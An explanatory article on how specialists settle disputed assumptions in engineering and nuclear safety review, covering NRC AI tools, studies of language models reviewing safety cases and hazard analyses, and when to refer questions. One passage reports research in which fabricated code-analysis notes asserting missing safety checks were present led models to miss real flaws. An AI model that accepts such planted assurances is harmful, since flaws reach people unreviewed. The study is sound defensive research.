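# How qualified specialists settle disputed assumptions and serious findings in engineering and safety review

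## What a safety review decides, and where the specialist comes in

In a safety review, people other than the designers read the design of a bridge, an aircraft, a chemical works or a nuclear plant, along with the analysis behind it, and decide whether it is safe enough for its stated use. This happens before anyone may build it, alter it or put it into operation. Much of the work is looking for mistakes and checking documents against rules, and software now does a growing part of it. Some questions remain open because engineers who know a subject equally well can disagree about how fast a crack will grow or how quickly a crew will react, and somebody has to choose which view to base the decision on. Adjudication is a reasoned decision on such a question by someone with the competence and authority to make it. Usually that person is a specialist, qualified to judge the question by training,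 experience and, where the law requires it, a licence.

### One change, from calculation to licence

Suppose the owner of a nuclear reactor wants to raise its rated heat output from 3,000 megawatts to 3,300, a change engineers call a power uprate. (The plant is invented and its figures are rounded.) A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the fission products in its fuel keep decaying. If normal cooling fails, this plant removes that heat by boiling water from a 320-tonne tank. The tank lasts about ten and a quarter hours at the old power and about nine hours at the new power.

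The designer's analysis derives those nine hours from the power level. It depends on assumptions, which are premises taken as given. The most important is that a crew can connect a second water supply within eight hours. The result must pass a test called the acceptance criterion, which here requires the tank to outlast the connection time by at least half an hour. Evidence is whatever supports a premise or a result, in this case the records of six drills, the slowest of which took seven hours.

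The next step is the hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system can cause harm. In one common method, the hazard and operability study, a team goes through the plant pipe by pipe with a fixed list of prompts ("no flow", "less flow", "reverse flow") and asks what would cause each and what would follow. At this plant, the team might notice that a flood severe enough to disable normal cooling could also block the road to the building where the hoses are kept.

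The owner then assembles a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main claim might be that the plant can lose normal cooling at 3,300 megawatts without damage to the fuel. That claim depends on smaller claims, each with its own evidence. "Safety case" is the British term. In American nuclear licensing, the safety analysis report and the licence application serve much the same purpose.

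A checker, who may work for the same company as the designer, goes through the calculation. An independent reviewer, who did not work on the design, reads the whole argument and writes findings. A finding is a reviewer's conclusion about the design or its documents, such as "the drills took place in daylight and good weather, so they do not support the eight-hour figure in a flood".

The approving authority, which for American civil reactors is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), comes last. Tony Nakanishi, a branch chief in its reactor licensing division, described the agency's part of the process to an NRC workshop in September 2025, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*. The agency and the owner talk before the application arrives. Staff then do an acceptance review to check whether the application is complete enough to examine. The detailed technical review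 covers roughly 120 technical areas and involves 17 branches of the agency. Staff send the owner requests for additional information and meanwhile draft a safety evaluation "with holes", which the owner's answers help to fill. The goal is to finish in under twelve months. If anyone at the NRC doubts the eight hours, they would naturally raise it in a request for additional information.

### Checking, verification and adjudication

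Checking means confirming whether a calculation is right, such as whether 3,300 megawatts and 320 tonnes of water give nine hours. Two competent engineers using the same inputs and method should get the same answer, and if they don't, at least one of them has made a mistake.

Verification checks whether the document meets the requirement, such as whether the margin is at least half an hour, or whether the application contains every analysis the guidance calls for and uses the current edition of the standard. Someone can usually answer these questions by comparing the document with the rule.

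Adjudication means choosing which of two defensible positions a decision will rest on. The owner allows eight hours to connect the hoses, since every drill took less. The independent reviewer thinks a short-handed crew working at night in a flood would need nine and a half. The uprate passes with half an hour to spare on the owner's figure, but on the reviewer's the tank runs dry half an hour before the hoses are connected. Rechecking the calculation won't settle this, because it is correct on both figures and neither side has broken a rule. At the old power the disagreement would not have mattered, since the tank met the criterion either way. The person who decides may also decline to choose and ask instead for a night drill, or a second hose store on the near side of the road.

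Practitioners use these words loosely. In nuclear quality assurance, "design verification" includes a good deal of checking, and at the NRC "adjudication" usually means a legal hearing. The question under review is therefore a better guide to the kind of work being done than the term used for it.

A high-consequence finding is also a reason to call in a specialist, because it could lead to death, serious injury or major loss if it were wrong. The conclusion that the tank is big enough is such a finding, even if everybody accepts eight hours.

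A recent change in American reactor licensing will probably produce more questions for specialists to settle. A rule the NRC finalised in October 2026 lets companies applying to build commercial reactors rely on test data from demonstration reactors run under the Departments of Energy and War. Applicants must identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), a news report based on the agency's release. They remain responsible for meeting the requirements, and the NRC still evaluates safety independently. Software can help list the differences, but good engineers will disagree about whether test results from one reactor are enough evidence about another.

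### What the software does in 2026

The NRC's main AI tool is SimplifAI, an internal chatbot it launched in August 2025. It runs on an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents instead of the web, according to officials in FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). The agency's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (Flanders) lists power uprates, licence renewals and inspection preparation among the uses for generative AI.

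The NRC has built "companions" for uprates, which combine SimplifAI with selected documents and ready-made instructions. Nearly all of what they do is retrieve or check information. The project manager's companion summarises the application and helps check whether the required parts are there. The technical reviewers' companion, which staff were still testing when Nakanishi spoke, compares an application with earlier ones and with questions the NRC has asked before. It also extracts the relevant terms of the plant's existing licence and supplies templates for the evaluation.

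The project manager's companion also sorts the technical sections of an application into three bins, with a reason for each. This is part of a graded review, in which some sections get closer attention than others, so the sorting affects which questions a specialist will examine carefully.

The agency describes all this as help for its staff. The NRC's public inventory, *How We Are Using AI*, says AI is no substitute "for professional judgment or legal interpretation". In January 2026 it listed two systems in use (SimplifAI and Microsoft's Copilot) and two in preparation. Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, told FedScoop in March that those four entries covered many separate uses, most of them still pilots. The agency's current position can be found on its website by searching for "super intelligence", the term that its *Super Intelligence* (2026) page adopted for AI after an executive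 order in September.

NRC reviews have become shorter, and in June 2026 Sall said that AI had shortened them. Graham (2026) reported the claim in the trade press in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. But the NRC's web page *Licensing Efficiencies*, last updated in December 2025, does not attribute any of the time saved to AI. According to the page, the review of TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor in Wyoming took 18 months instead of a planned 27, the second Kairos Hermes test reactor took 10 instead of 14, and NuScale's standard design took 22 instead of 24. The page lists AI under work in progress, with a pilot on an enrichment plant application and staff using Copilot to find precedents and compare documents. It also lists a dozen other measures, including tighter deadlines and the reuse of environmental findings from earlier reviews.

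The dates support the same conclusion. The NRC finished reviewing Hermes 2 and NuScale before SimplifAI existed, and the tool could have affected only the last few months of the Kemmerer review. Sall may well be right about the 2026 reviews, but the published figures can't show it because they predate 2026 and don't separate the effect of AI from that of everything else that changed.

Applicants have also begun to use AI. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced a test in which Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, wrote one chapter of a licence application for a generic gas-cooled reactor. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the 208-page chapter took about a day, while a team would need four to six weeks. Gordian worked from safety documents that specialists had already written, and instructions from experts required it to cite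 them. A specialist who read the chapter judged it about right for a "Revision 0 document", or first draft.

The department's spokesperson also said that Gordian had trouble telling a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. The operating range is where the plant normally runs, and the safety limit is the value it must never pass. Confusing the two is a serious error, and a chapter can make it even when the arithmetic is correct and every number has a citation.

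The department wants AI to write first drafts and experts to spend their time on review. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) opposes producing licensing documents this way to save time. It also warns of conflicts of interest, because AI companies are investing in the nuclear firms that will power their data centres. The Gordian test gives some support to critics of the drafts' quality, though it was a proof of concept on a preliminary design, and a careful reader did catch the fault.

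AI adoption at nuclear plants looks very broad, though the AI companies' own statements are more modest. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes IEEE Spectrum as reporting that nearly all of the 94 American reactors had the chance to bring in AI this year "and most have taken it". Nuclearn, whose software searches plant records and speeds up regulatory paperwork, counts more than 65 American partners, not all of them operating plants. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported that Atomic Canyon, which makes the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), announced "fleetwide availability" in August. Availability doesn't show how many engineers use the tool, or for what.

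The Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) began with two assistants after a six-month pilot. One answers questions using regulations and industry guidance, and the other finds past events that resemble a current problem, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. A third, for troubleshooting, is still in development. In the talk *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, Austin (2026), the project's manager at the industry research body EPRI, described the third assistant's purpose as "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions". The title slide carried a warning that every screenshot showed unverified output.

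IEEE Spectrum offers the reassurance that the NIVA and Nuclearn models are under human oversight and kept well away from plant operations. That is fair for the search tools, but it will need to be re-examined once software is proposing what to do about a failing pump. Some plants have gone further on their own. Burkett (2025) reported in *AI at work* that employees of the operator Southern Nuclear have built tools for maintenance, operations and safety, with thousands of documented uses.

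None of these tools has replaced a human signature. Engineers still sign the calculation and the check, a company officer still signs the licence application under oath or affirmation, and an NRC official signs the approval. Where a licensed engineer must seal the work, the engineer is also legally expected to be in "responsible charge" of it, meaning to have real control and knowledge of it. It is much less clear what these people must do before they sign. Nakanishi told the workshop that there must be a "human in the loop", which could mean anything from a glance at the work to a week of study.

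### How adjudication fails

The decision about the tank can go wrong even with every signature in place, for example if the question never reaches a specialist. Suppose the software compares the uprate application with a dozen earlier ones, all of which assumed eight hours, and finds nothing unusual. The section then gets a lighter review, and nobody asks about the flood.

Something similar can happen before the regulator is involved. A federal rule, 50.59, lets owners make certain plant changes without asking the NRC first, so the owner's own screening determines which changes the agency reviews in advance. The agenda in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists a talk by Nuclearn on using AI in this screening, given at the September 2025 workshop. Human decisions also limit what reaches specialists. The NRC counts it as an efficiency to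 confine its outside panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, to "novel and noteworthy issues". An old assumption that is no longer true may not seem novel or noteworthy, so the panel might not review it.

The question can also reach a specialist who does not examine it. The reviewer opens a fluent draft evaluation that concludes eight hours is acceptable and accurately cites all six drills. It is late in a twelve-month schedule, so the reviewer is under pressure to accept the draft. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking, adds to that pressure. The reviewer signs without asking what the weather was like on the days of the drills. Anyone who opens the file later will see the same qualified signature they would have seen if the reviewer had spent a week on the question.

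## What automated review can settle and what it cannot

Automated review uses software, from fixed rules to large language models, to check engineering or safety documents. How far a reviewer can trust a fluent draft depends on how the software produced it. A fixed rule might confirm that every instrument on a drawing also appears in the instrument list. It gives the same answer each time and covers only what its author thought of. A language model can comment on an argument that nobody wrote a rule for, but somebody has to check the comment.

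### From criteria to findings

A model's review of a safety document usually has four steps. People write the review criteria into a prompt, software fetches relevant evidence, and the model checks each claim against the criteria, then lists its findings.

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested most of this sequence on assurance cases, the family of structured arguments that includes safety cases. They took four criteria from the standard for Goal Structuring Notation, which sets out an argument as a tree of claims, reasoning steps and evidence. The criteria are whether a reader can trace each claim to its evidence; whether the structure is sound, with no circular arguments or claims left without support; whether the wording is complete and unambiguous; and whether the evidence is enough for the conclusion or some further fact could defeat it. The prompt for each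 criterion contained its definition, an explanation of the notation and the whole argument as text. Fuller versions also included instructions to name each faulty element, describe the fault and suggest a repair, and the fullest added a worked example.

Yu and colleagues left out retrieval, so the models had the argument but not the documents it cited. Other systems do retrieve evidence. In *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (2026), the model can run calculations and query a database of the connections in a piping diagram. *From Detection to Action* (2026) reports that plant knowledge is spread across many kinds of document, and that searching only the text often misses the relationships between them. In the uprate application, a text search for the hose connection time would find the drill records but could easily miss the site drawing that shows the road inside the flood zone.

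Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) reviewed four cases, for an infusion pump, a lane management system, part of Baidu's self-driving software and a messaging server. With four criteria, three prompt styles and five runs of each combination, this produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers then rated every review for informativeness, usefulness and coherence (meaning freedom from invented content), from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst. These ratings record a knowledgeable reader's opinion of the reviews. A safety engineer would most like to know what share of the flaws the models found, but the ratings can't show this because there was no answer key listing the true flaws.

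Averaged over the three measures, reviews from the most basic prompt scored between 2.9 and 3.6. Adding instructions and a worked example improved the averages to between 1.95 (DeepSeek-R1) and about 2.5. Usefulness was weaker, and even with the fullest prompt, DeepSeek-R1's reviews scored about 3 for usefulness on every criterion except structure, where they scored 1.9.

In the infusion pump case, DeepSeek-R1 correctly found that the claim "Overinfusion is mitigated" had no support. Gemini wrongly flagged the underinfusion claim as unsupported too, though it had plenty of support. The people who wrote the case had labelled both claims G3, and the model apparently confused them. All the models also tended to flag cited documents as problems when they had not been given those documents. Yu and colleagues count these as mistakes, which seems a little harsh, since a human reviewer with the same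 file might well have asked for the documents.

The models also graded each case from 1 to 5, and their grades barely agreed. Fleiss' kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. It was below zero in nine of twelve comparisons and never rose above 0.15. Kappa overstates the disagreement here because it counts a 3 against a 4 as a full disagreement, and every model's average grade fell between 2.5 and 3.75. Even so, a grade of 3 from any of the models would be of little use to an engineer.

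### How good machine hazard analysis is

Hazard analysis is more demanding for a model, which has to come up with the scenarios as well as judge them. The early results are now out of date. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, found useful information in 64% of a model's responses. In 2024, Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, cites both figures as signs that the technology is useful but inconsistent.

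*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the same piping diagram and a standard prompt, then compared their worksheets with one that experts had prepared for a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Every model scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. The most prolific model wrote about 34 scenarios per worksheet, of which about six to thirteen would be valid at those rates. The safeguards relied heavily on people following procedures. The gap between similarity and validity matters to anyone buying such a tool, because similarity is easy to measure and a vendor could truthfully quote a high score even if most of the scenarios were invalid.

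Those models belong to the GPT-4o generation. The best evidence on newer models comes from the car industry. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 hazard assessments that certified engineers had made in industrial projects, all about a vehicle that produces drive force when it shouldn't. It tested nine models on these assessments, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model had to describe the hazard and then rate its severity, how often drivers meet the situation (exposure) and how well a driver could avoid the harm (controllability). A lookup table in the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, turns the three ratings into a risk class, which determines how strict the later safety requirements are.

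The best model, GPT-5.5, reached a macro-F1 of 0.261 on the risk class, where 1 is perfect. Macro-F1 averages over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Plain accuracy was higher, but the best figure was 53%. Wu and colleagues also wrote a crude set of rules that used no AI. One rule, for example, rated any pedestrian collision at the top severity. The rules scored 0.171 on the risk class, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt, and they scored higher than 13 on controllability.

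Although Wu and colleagues describe the models' hazard descriptions as plausible, no model scored above 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the causal chain that leads to the accident. The models nearly always named the right people at risk, but typical answers left out something important, such as the fact that the road ran downhill. In another case, a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing from 40 km/h. The engineers thought a driver could usually control the situation, but the model rated it nearly uncontrollable, which moved the hazard up two risk classes.

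That error was on the cautious side, but many others were not. When Wu and colleagues told the models to write out their reasoning before answering, the models put 41.0% of real safety hazards in the class that needs no special safety measures, up from 14.9%. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step instructions had made the reviews read better. The tasks differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but together they are a reason not to take well-laid-out reasoning as a sign that the answer is right.

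SAFARI covers one kind of malfunction, and each prompt included only three worked examples. Stronger models have come out since. Some of the gap probably comes from conventions about what counts as "controllable" that a model could learn from a few hundred past assessments, so the scores may well rise quickly.

Automated systems can already produce HAZOP studies quickly, but the quality of those studies is much less certain. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a system that writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. A specialist who spent two minutes on each row would need most of a working day to read them. Liang and Sin couldn't validate the output against industrial studies because few are available, so they relied on experts' opinions of it.

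In *ChemE-as-Code*, Schweidtmann (2026) had AI agents draft a preliminary design for a whole ammonia plant. The design sessions cost $224 in model fees. The package includes a HAZOP, but no independent engineer has reviewed the design. Schweidtmann distinguishes proposed, checked and approved work. Only a responsible engineer can approve a design, and a HAZOP still needs a team. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) includes forming a team of specialists in the first of its four basic steps, so a worksheet produced without a team is at most material for a HAZOP. When Schweidtmann planted faults in the design, the automated checks found those their rules covered and missed the rest.

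### Models check alarms and accept assurances

Reviews increasingly use one tool's output as evidence for the next. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured what happens when that evidence is false. They took functions with known security flaws, along with the repaired versions, and asked models to judge each one using notes from a code-analysis program. Some of the notes were fabricated, either as false assurances that a missing safety check was present, with the line cited, or as false alarms that a check in the repaired version was missing. A model could refute either kind by reading the function.

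False assurances cut the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. On the main set of functions, the drop was statistically significant for five of the eleven model set-ups, which came from four vendors. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it. One DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Yet when Liu and Gao asked the same model only to check the notes, it refuted about three quarters of the false claims of each kind, so it had left many false assurances undisputed that it was able to refute. Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm sends the model to look for the missing check, while an assurance gives it a reason to stop looking.

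This is a problem for the review of safety cases, which consist almost entirely of assurances such as "A crew can connect the hoses within eight hours." Liu and Gao did not test safety documents, but models are unlikely to do better on them. In their code, the refutation was a few lines away from the assurance, while the evidence against the eight-hour claim may not be in the application at all.

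Asking the model to be careful is a poor remedy. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of functions, but by only 7 points on new functions, a gain that could have been chance. It worked better to have the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then do the review with the refuted notes labelled as refuted. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points and a second model's by 6, though the second gain could also have been chance.

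A hazard analysis tool can also fail in ways that cause harm, and in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used theirs to analyse itself. The tool uses Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding cases where a controller creates danger by giving, withholding or mistiming a command. Ordinary code creates a blank for every combination of controller, command and type of error, and an AI model must fill each blank or explain why it doesn't apply, so no category is left out by accident. The number of unsafe control actions found still varies widely between models. On ordinary hardware such as an infusion pump, the average ranged from 45 per system with one vendor's model to 183 with another's.

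For the self-analysis, Tetteh and colleagues had drawn up eight principles for governing such tools, such as logging every call to the model and blocking the export of a report with unresolved errors. When two strong models analysed the tool, they touched on all eight between them, while a weaker pair touched on three. Tetteh and colleagues conclude that the strength of the model is the limiting factor. Their evidence is thin, because the scores came from a keyword search and the weaker pair touched on six of the eight in a run where the prompt contained no principles. Even a perfect score would not rule out a hazard that both the researchers and the models overlooked.

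### Why some questions stay open

Siddique gives three reasons why no benchmark can fully settle the quality of a safety analysis. The right answer can depend on the setting, nobody can verify in advance that a list of hazards is complete, and experts legitimately disagree. Two other reasons are that facts may be missing from the file and that some questions are choices about tolerable risk or legal authority.

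Missing facts are the easiest problem to solve. The uprate application omits the weather on the drill days, but the plant's logs probably record it. Better retrieval will find more of these facts, and a better model will more often detect that one is missing and request it. These improvements should resolve many questions that now go to a specialist. Search can't settle other questions because the evidence doesn't exist yet, for example if the crew has never connected the hoses at night.

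The severity of a failure depends on the setting. In Siddique's example, an unexpected movement of a robot's arm is a minor hazard in a supervised factory cell, a serious one in a rehabilitation clinic, and a critical one in the home of someone with dementia. SAFARI's models often omitted details of the setting, even when the scenario supplied them. Newer models will probably omit them less often, but they will still lack information nobody wrote down, such as the fact that the night shift is two people short every August.

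A better model will find more hazards, so omissions should fall as models improve. Reviewers will still be uncertain about what is missing, because there is no complete list to check against before the plant runs, and some failures are discovered only through an accident years later. That uncertainty may become easier to forget as lists grow, since a list of 183 items looks more complete than a list of 45.

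Experts disagree even on the answer keys that researchers use to grade the models. Two engineers reviewed every SAFARI case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. In *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), two safety experts agreed only weakly on the quality of machine-written objections to a safety case. In *Beyond Words* (2024), a study of security risk analysis, the researchers let expert reviewers extend the answer key as they went because, they argued, risk analysis has no universal truth to grade against.

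Some of this disagreement comes from errors that a good model could clear up by pointing to a misread table or an overlooked test. Better models alone won't reduce the rest. If the evidence is compatible with both eight hours and nine and a half, a model's choice between them won't settle the question. New evidence could, and a model might help design the night drill that would produce it.

However capable a model is, it can't settle how much risk is tolerable. Software can calculate how often the tank's half-hour margin would fail, but whether that is often enough to refuse the uprate depends on how much risk the public should have to bear and at what cost. Even a model that understood the plant better than anyone at the NRC would have no legal power to approve the application unless the law changed.

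### Asking several models

People usually compensate for an unreliable reviewer by adding more reviewers. If three models from three companies all clear a section of the application, the strength of that evidence depends on whether the models make the same mistakes.

Suppose three models review 1,000 sections, of which 100 contain a serious flaw. Each model misses 20 of the 100 and, for simplicity, never flags a sound section. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three models miss the same flaw is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so on average fewer than one flawed section gets past all three.

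Now suppose that each model still misses twenty of the 100 flawed sections, but ten of those misses come from a blind spot that all the models share. Adding more models with the same blind spot would not catch those ten. Each model's other ten misses fall independently among the remaining 90 flawed sections, so each model misses one in nine of them, and all three miss the same section only about 0.1 times on average. In total, about ten flawed sections get through.

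| Models that clear a section | Flawed sections that get past all of them | Chance that a cleared section is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 1 in 46 |
| Three, independent misses | 0.8 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| Three, half of each model's misses shared | 10.1 | 1 in 90 |
| Ten, half of each model's misses shared | 10.0 | 1 in 91 |

Adding a second and third model cuts the risk more than twentyfold if the models' errors are independent, but only roughly halves it if they have the shared blind spot. In that case, adding seven more barely reduces it further. Siddique's mathematical model of human and AI review includes a term for shared blind spots for this reason.

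The figure of one half is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real figure for safety reviews. One reason to think it is large is that models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five models from different makers readings in which several sensors were high at once, each still below its own limit. That pattern would worry an experienced operator, but none of the models consistently gave a precautionary warning. The same models were almost perfect when a single sensor crossed its limit. They were older or smaller models, and newer ones may do better, but a vote among the five would have produced confident agreement on the wrong answer. The susceptibility to false assurances that Liu and Gao found also appeared in models from more than one company.

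Models can disagree about whether a case merits a 2 or a 4 and still miss the same flaw in it. The near-zero agreement that Yu and colleagues measured among four models concerns overall grades, so it does not show that the models' errors are independent. All four flagged documents they had never received, and all four overlooked some unsupported claims.

Disagreement between models is a more useful signal than agreement. When two capable models differ about a hazard, either at least one is wrong or the question is open, and both possibilities are worth an engineer's time. Tetteh and colleagues therefore built their tool to show engineers where models differ rather than average their answers.

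A different kind of check may also add more than another model of the same kind. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, compared fixed checks with a model acting as judge on the output of a marketing chatbot. They agreed little more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.13), largely because they caught different things. The fixed checks found slow responses and requests sent to the wrong component, which the judge couldn't detect from the text, and the judge found poor content that had passed the checks. Reactors are very different from chatbots, but the same reasoning applies. Three models that read the same application all lack whatever information it omits, even if they were trained differently. Phoning the plant to ask about the weather during the drills would probably help more than adding a fourth model.

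## Deciding which questions go to a specialist

Referral means sending a question from automated or routine review to a specialist. A flood specialist might need a week to give an opinion on a single figure, so a review with several hundred open questions can't refer them all. The useful tests for choosing which to refer are how bad the result would be if the answer were wrong, whether the answer changes the conclusion, whether reviewers disagree, whether the situation is new, and how hard it would be to undo a decision based on the answer.

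### What each test catches

A reviewer should judge how severe an error would be separately from how likely it seems, because the likelihood is often what is in dispute. A wrong label on a car park drain can wait, but a wrong figure for connecting the hoses could lead to damaged fuel, so that figure should go to a specialist even if the reviewer expects the owner to be right.

It is usually possible to calculate whether the answer changes the conclusion. The uprated plant's tank lasts nine hours and must outlast the connection time by half an hour, so the conclusion changes at a connection time of eight and a half hours. This is the switching value, the value of an uncertain quantity at which the conclusion of the analysis changes. The owner's eight hours and the reviewer's nine and a half fall on opposite sides of it.

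Disagreement is the easiest test to automate, but a rule that referred every difference in grade would send specialists far too many questions. The four models in Yu and colleagues' experiment, for example, barely agreed on their grades. A difference is worth referring when each side has a reason that the other hasn't answered. If one reviewer has misread a table, a checker can correct the mistake. Agreement is weak grounds for not referring a question, since a dozen earlier applications may have copied the eight-hour figure from one another.

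Novelty can be hard to spot because an old assumption may be applied under new conditions. Eight hours may have been the accepted figure at this plant for twenty years, but it left two and a quarter hours to spare at the old power and leaves one hour at the new power.

If a power uprate proves to be a mistake, the operator can return the reactor to 3,000 megawatts within a week, but the foundations of a finished dam can't be changed so easily. Reversing the uprate helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, and an error in the assumed hose time would not show until a flood. A reviewer should treat this kind of decision as permanent.

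Some of these tests matter more than others. If no plausible answer would change the conclusion, the dispute doesn't need to go to a specialist. If the answer could change the conclusion and an error could kill someone, the question should go to a specialist even when nobody disagrees. Novelty and irreversibility matter most in borderline cases, where they can justify referring a question that might otherwise have stayed in routine review.

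### A tank that overfills

In this invented example, a fuel depot has a storage tank that can overfill. Filling runs past its normal stopping point about once in ten years (0.1 a year). An automatic trip should then close the inlet valve, but it fails with probability 0.01. An alarm also sounds, but the operators may miss it. If fuel spills, it ignites with probability 0.5. The company's limit for such fires is one in ten thousand years (0.0001 a year).

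The analyst multiplies these together, with *p* as the probability that the operators miss the alarm:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 × *p* = 0.0005 × *p* fires a year

The design passes if operators miss one alarm in ten (*p* = 0.1), as the analyst thinks, but fails if they miss every alarm (*p* = 1), as a reviewer assumes by giving them no credit. The switching value, the *p* at which the result changes, is 0.0001 ÷ 0.0005, or 0.2.

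| Probability that operators miss the alarm | Fires a year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the analyst) | 0.00005 | Passes |
| 0.15 | 0.000075 | Passes |
| 0.2 (switching value) | 0.0001 | Exactly at the limit |
| 1 (the reviewer) | 0.0005 | Fails by a factor of five |

A dispute between 0.1 and 0.15 doesn't need a specialist, because both figures pass. The reviewers need only record the disagreement and why it didn't affect the result. A dispute between 0.1 and 1 needs a decision, because the choice of figure does affect the result.

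That decision only requires establishing whether operators miss more than one in five alarms, which is easier than establishing whether they miss 10% or 13%. The reviewer may also have a good reason for allowing no credit for operator response, such as the alarm and the trip both reading the same level gauge. If a stuck gauge causes half of all trip failures, the operators get no alarm in that half. Even if they miss only one in ten of the other alarms, the probability that they fail to respond when the trip fails is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55, which is well above the switching value. Drill records showing that operators are alert wouldn't justify the analyst's figure in that case, because the error is treating two linked failures as independent.

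A switching value holds only while the other inputs stay the same. Suppose reviewers disagree over whether *p* is 0.1 or 0.15, and over whether the ignition probability is 0.5 or 0.7. Either higher figure alone gives a passing result, at 0.000075 and 0.00007 fires a year respectively, but both together give 0.000105, which fails. A team that judged each dispute separately would miss this, so someone should rerun the calculation with all the unfavourable figures at once before dropping any dispute. Software is well suited to this, but it can't help with a cause of fire that nobody included in the calculation.

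### How far the reviewer must stand from the work

The main safety standards require a more independent reviewer when the possible harm is more severe. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, sets a minimum level of independence for whoever assesses the safety of the whole installation. An independent person, even one from the same department, is enough if the worst outcome is a minor injury, but the assessor must come from an independent organisation if very many people could die.

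In between, the standard allows a choice. Where one person could die, the minimum is an independent person or department, and where several could die, it is an independent department or organisation. The stricter option is more appropriate if the company has little experience of similar designs, or if the design is complex or novel. For the design of the safety system, the required independence rises with the safety integrity level, a rating from 1 to 4 of how reliable the system must be.

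ISO 26262, the car standard, sets its assessment requirements by risk class, from A to D. It doesn't require a full safety assessment for A or B. For C, the assessor must come from a different team with a different direct superior. For D, the assessor must come from a department or organisation with its own management and resources, and no stake in the decision to release the product.

The review of the hazard analysis is an exception because it needs the highest grade of independence whatever the class. The hazard analysis determines the class, so without this rule, an analyst who rated a hazard too low would also lower the independence of the person meant to catch the mistake. The machine ratings in SAFARI often put real hazards in the lowest class, which is another reason to keep the rule.

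Neither scale determines how closely the reviewer looks. An assessor from another organisation can still read past the eight-hour figure.

### The NRC raises its threshold

The NRC has to decide what deserves attention across a whole industry, and in 2026 it changed how it does this at operating plants. Its inspectors grade their findings by colour, from green (very low safety significance) through white and yellow to red. Problems below green are called "minor". The plant must fix them, but inspectors don't count them as findings or analyse them further. Inspectors use the "more than minor" test to separate findings from minor problems.

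Under the old test, inspectors could write up a problem that might "reasonably be viewed as a precursor to a significant event". Nobody had defined the phrase, and people with similar training interpreted such wording differently, according to the NRC's *Summary of the Staff’s Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria*. Older NRC guidance also told inspectors that a problem could count even if the equipment still worked.

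The new test, in force since 18 May 2026, depends on an error's actual impact. Under the NRC staff's February proposal, an error is more than minor if it shuts down the reactor, but minor if it only might make the plant less reliable in future. An error affecting a safety system is more than minor if it leaves the system inoperable or unavailable. This includes a design or calculation error that removes the grounds for thinking the system would work. An error that reduces the system's margin but leaves it operable is minor.

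The detailed guidance is a little less strict. A system that stayed operable only because of repairs, a workaround or a new analysis still gets a green finding, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). If headquarters agrees, inspectors can also document a problem that fails the test but is novel, keeps recurring or removes a large part of the margin. The NRC was still rolling out the test in August, when its *Change Notice 26-036* (2026) added the test to the guidance on effluents and transport.

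A companion rule in the NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2026) comes close to using the switching value in practice. It lets inspectors stop pursuing an ambiguous requirement when resolving it would take considerable effort and the answer could not make the problem worse than green. They must first establish that green is the worst case, using screening questions or a bounding analysis. Once an issue has used 16 hours of headquarters support, managers should consider stopping. The rule does not apply when the NRC thinks the requirement is clear and the plant merely disagrees.

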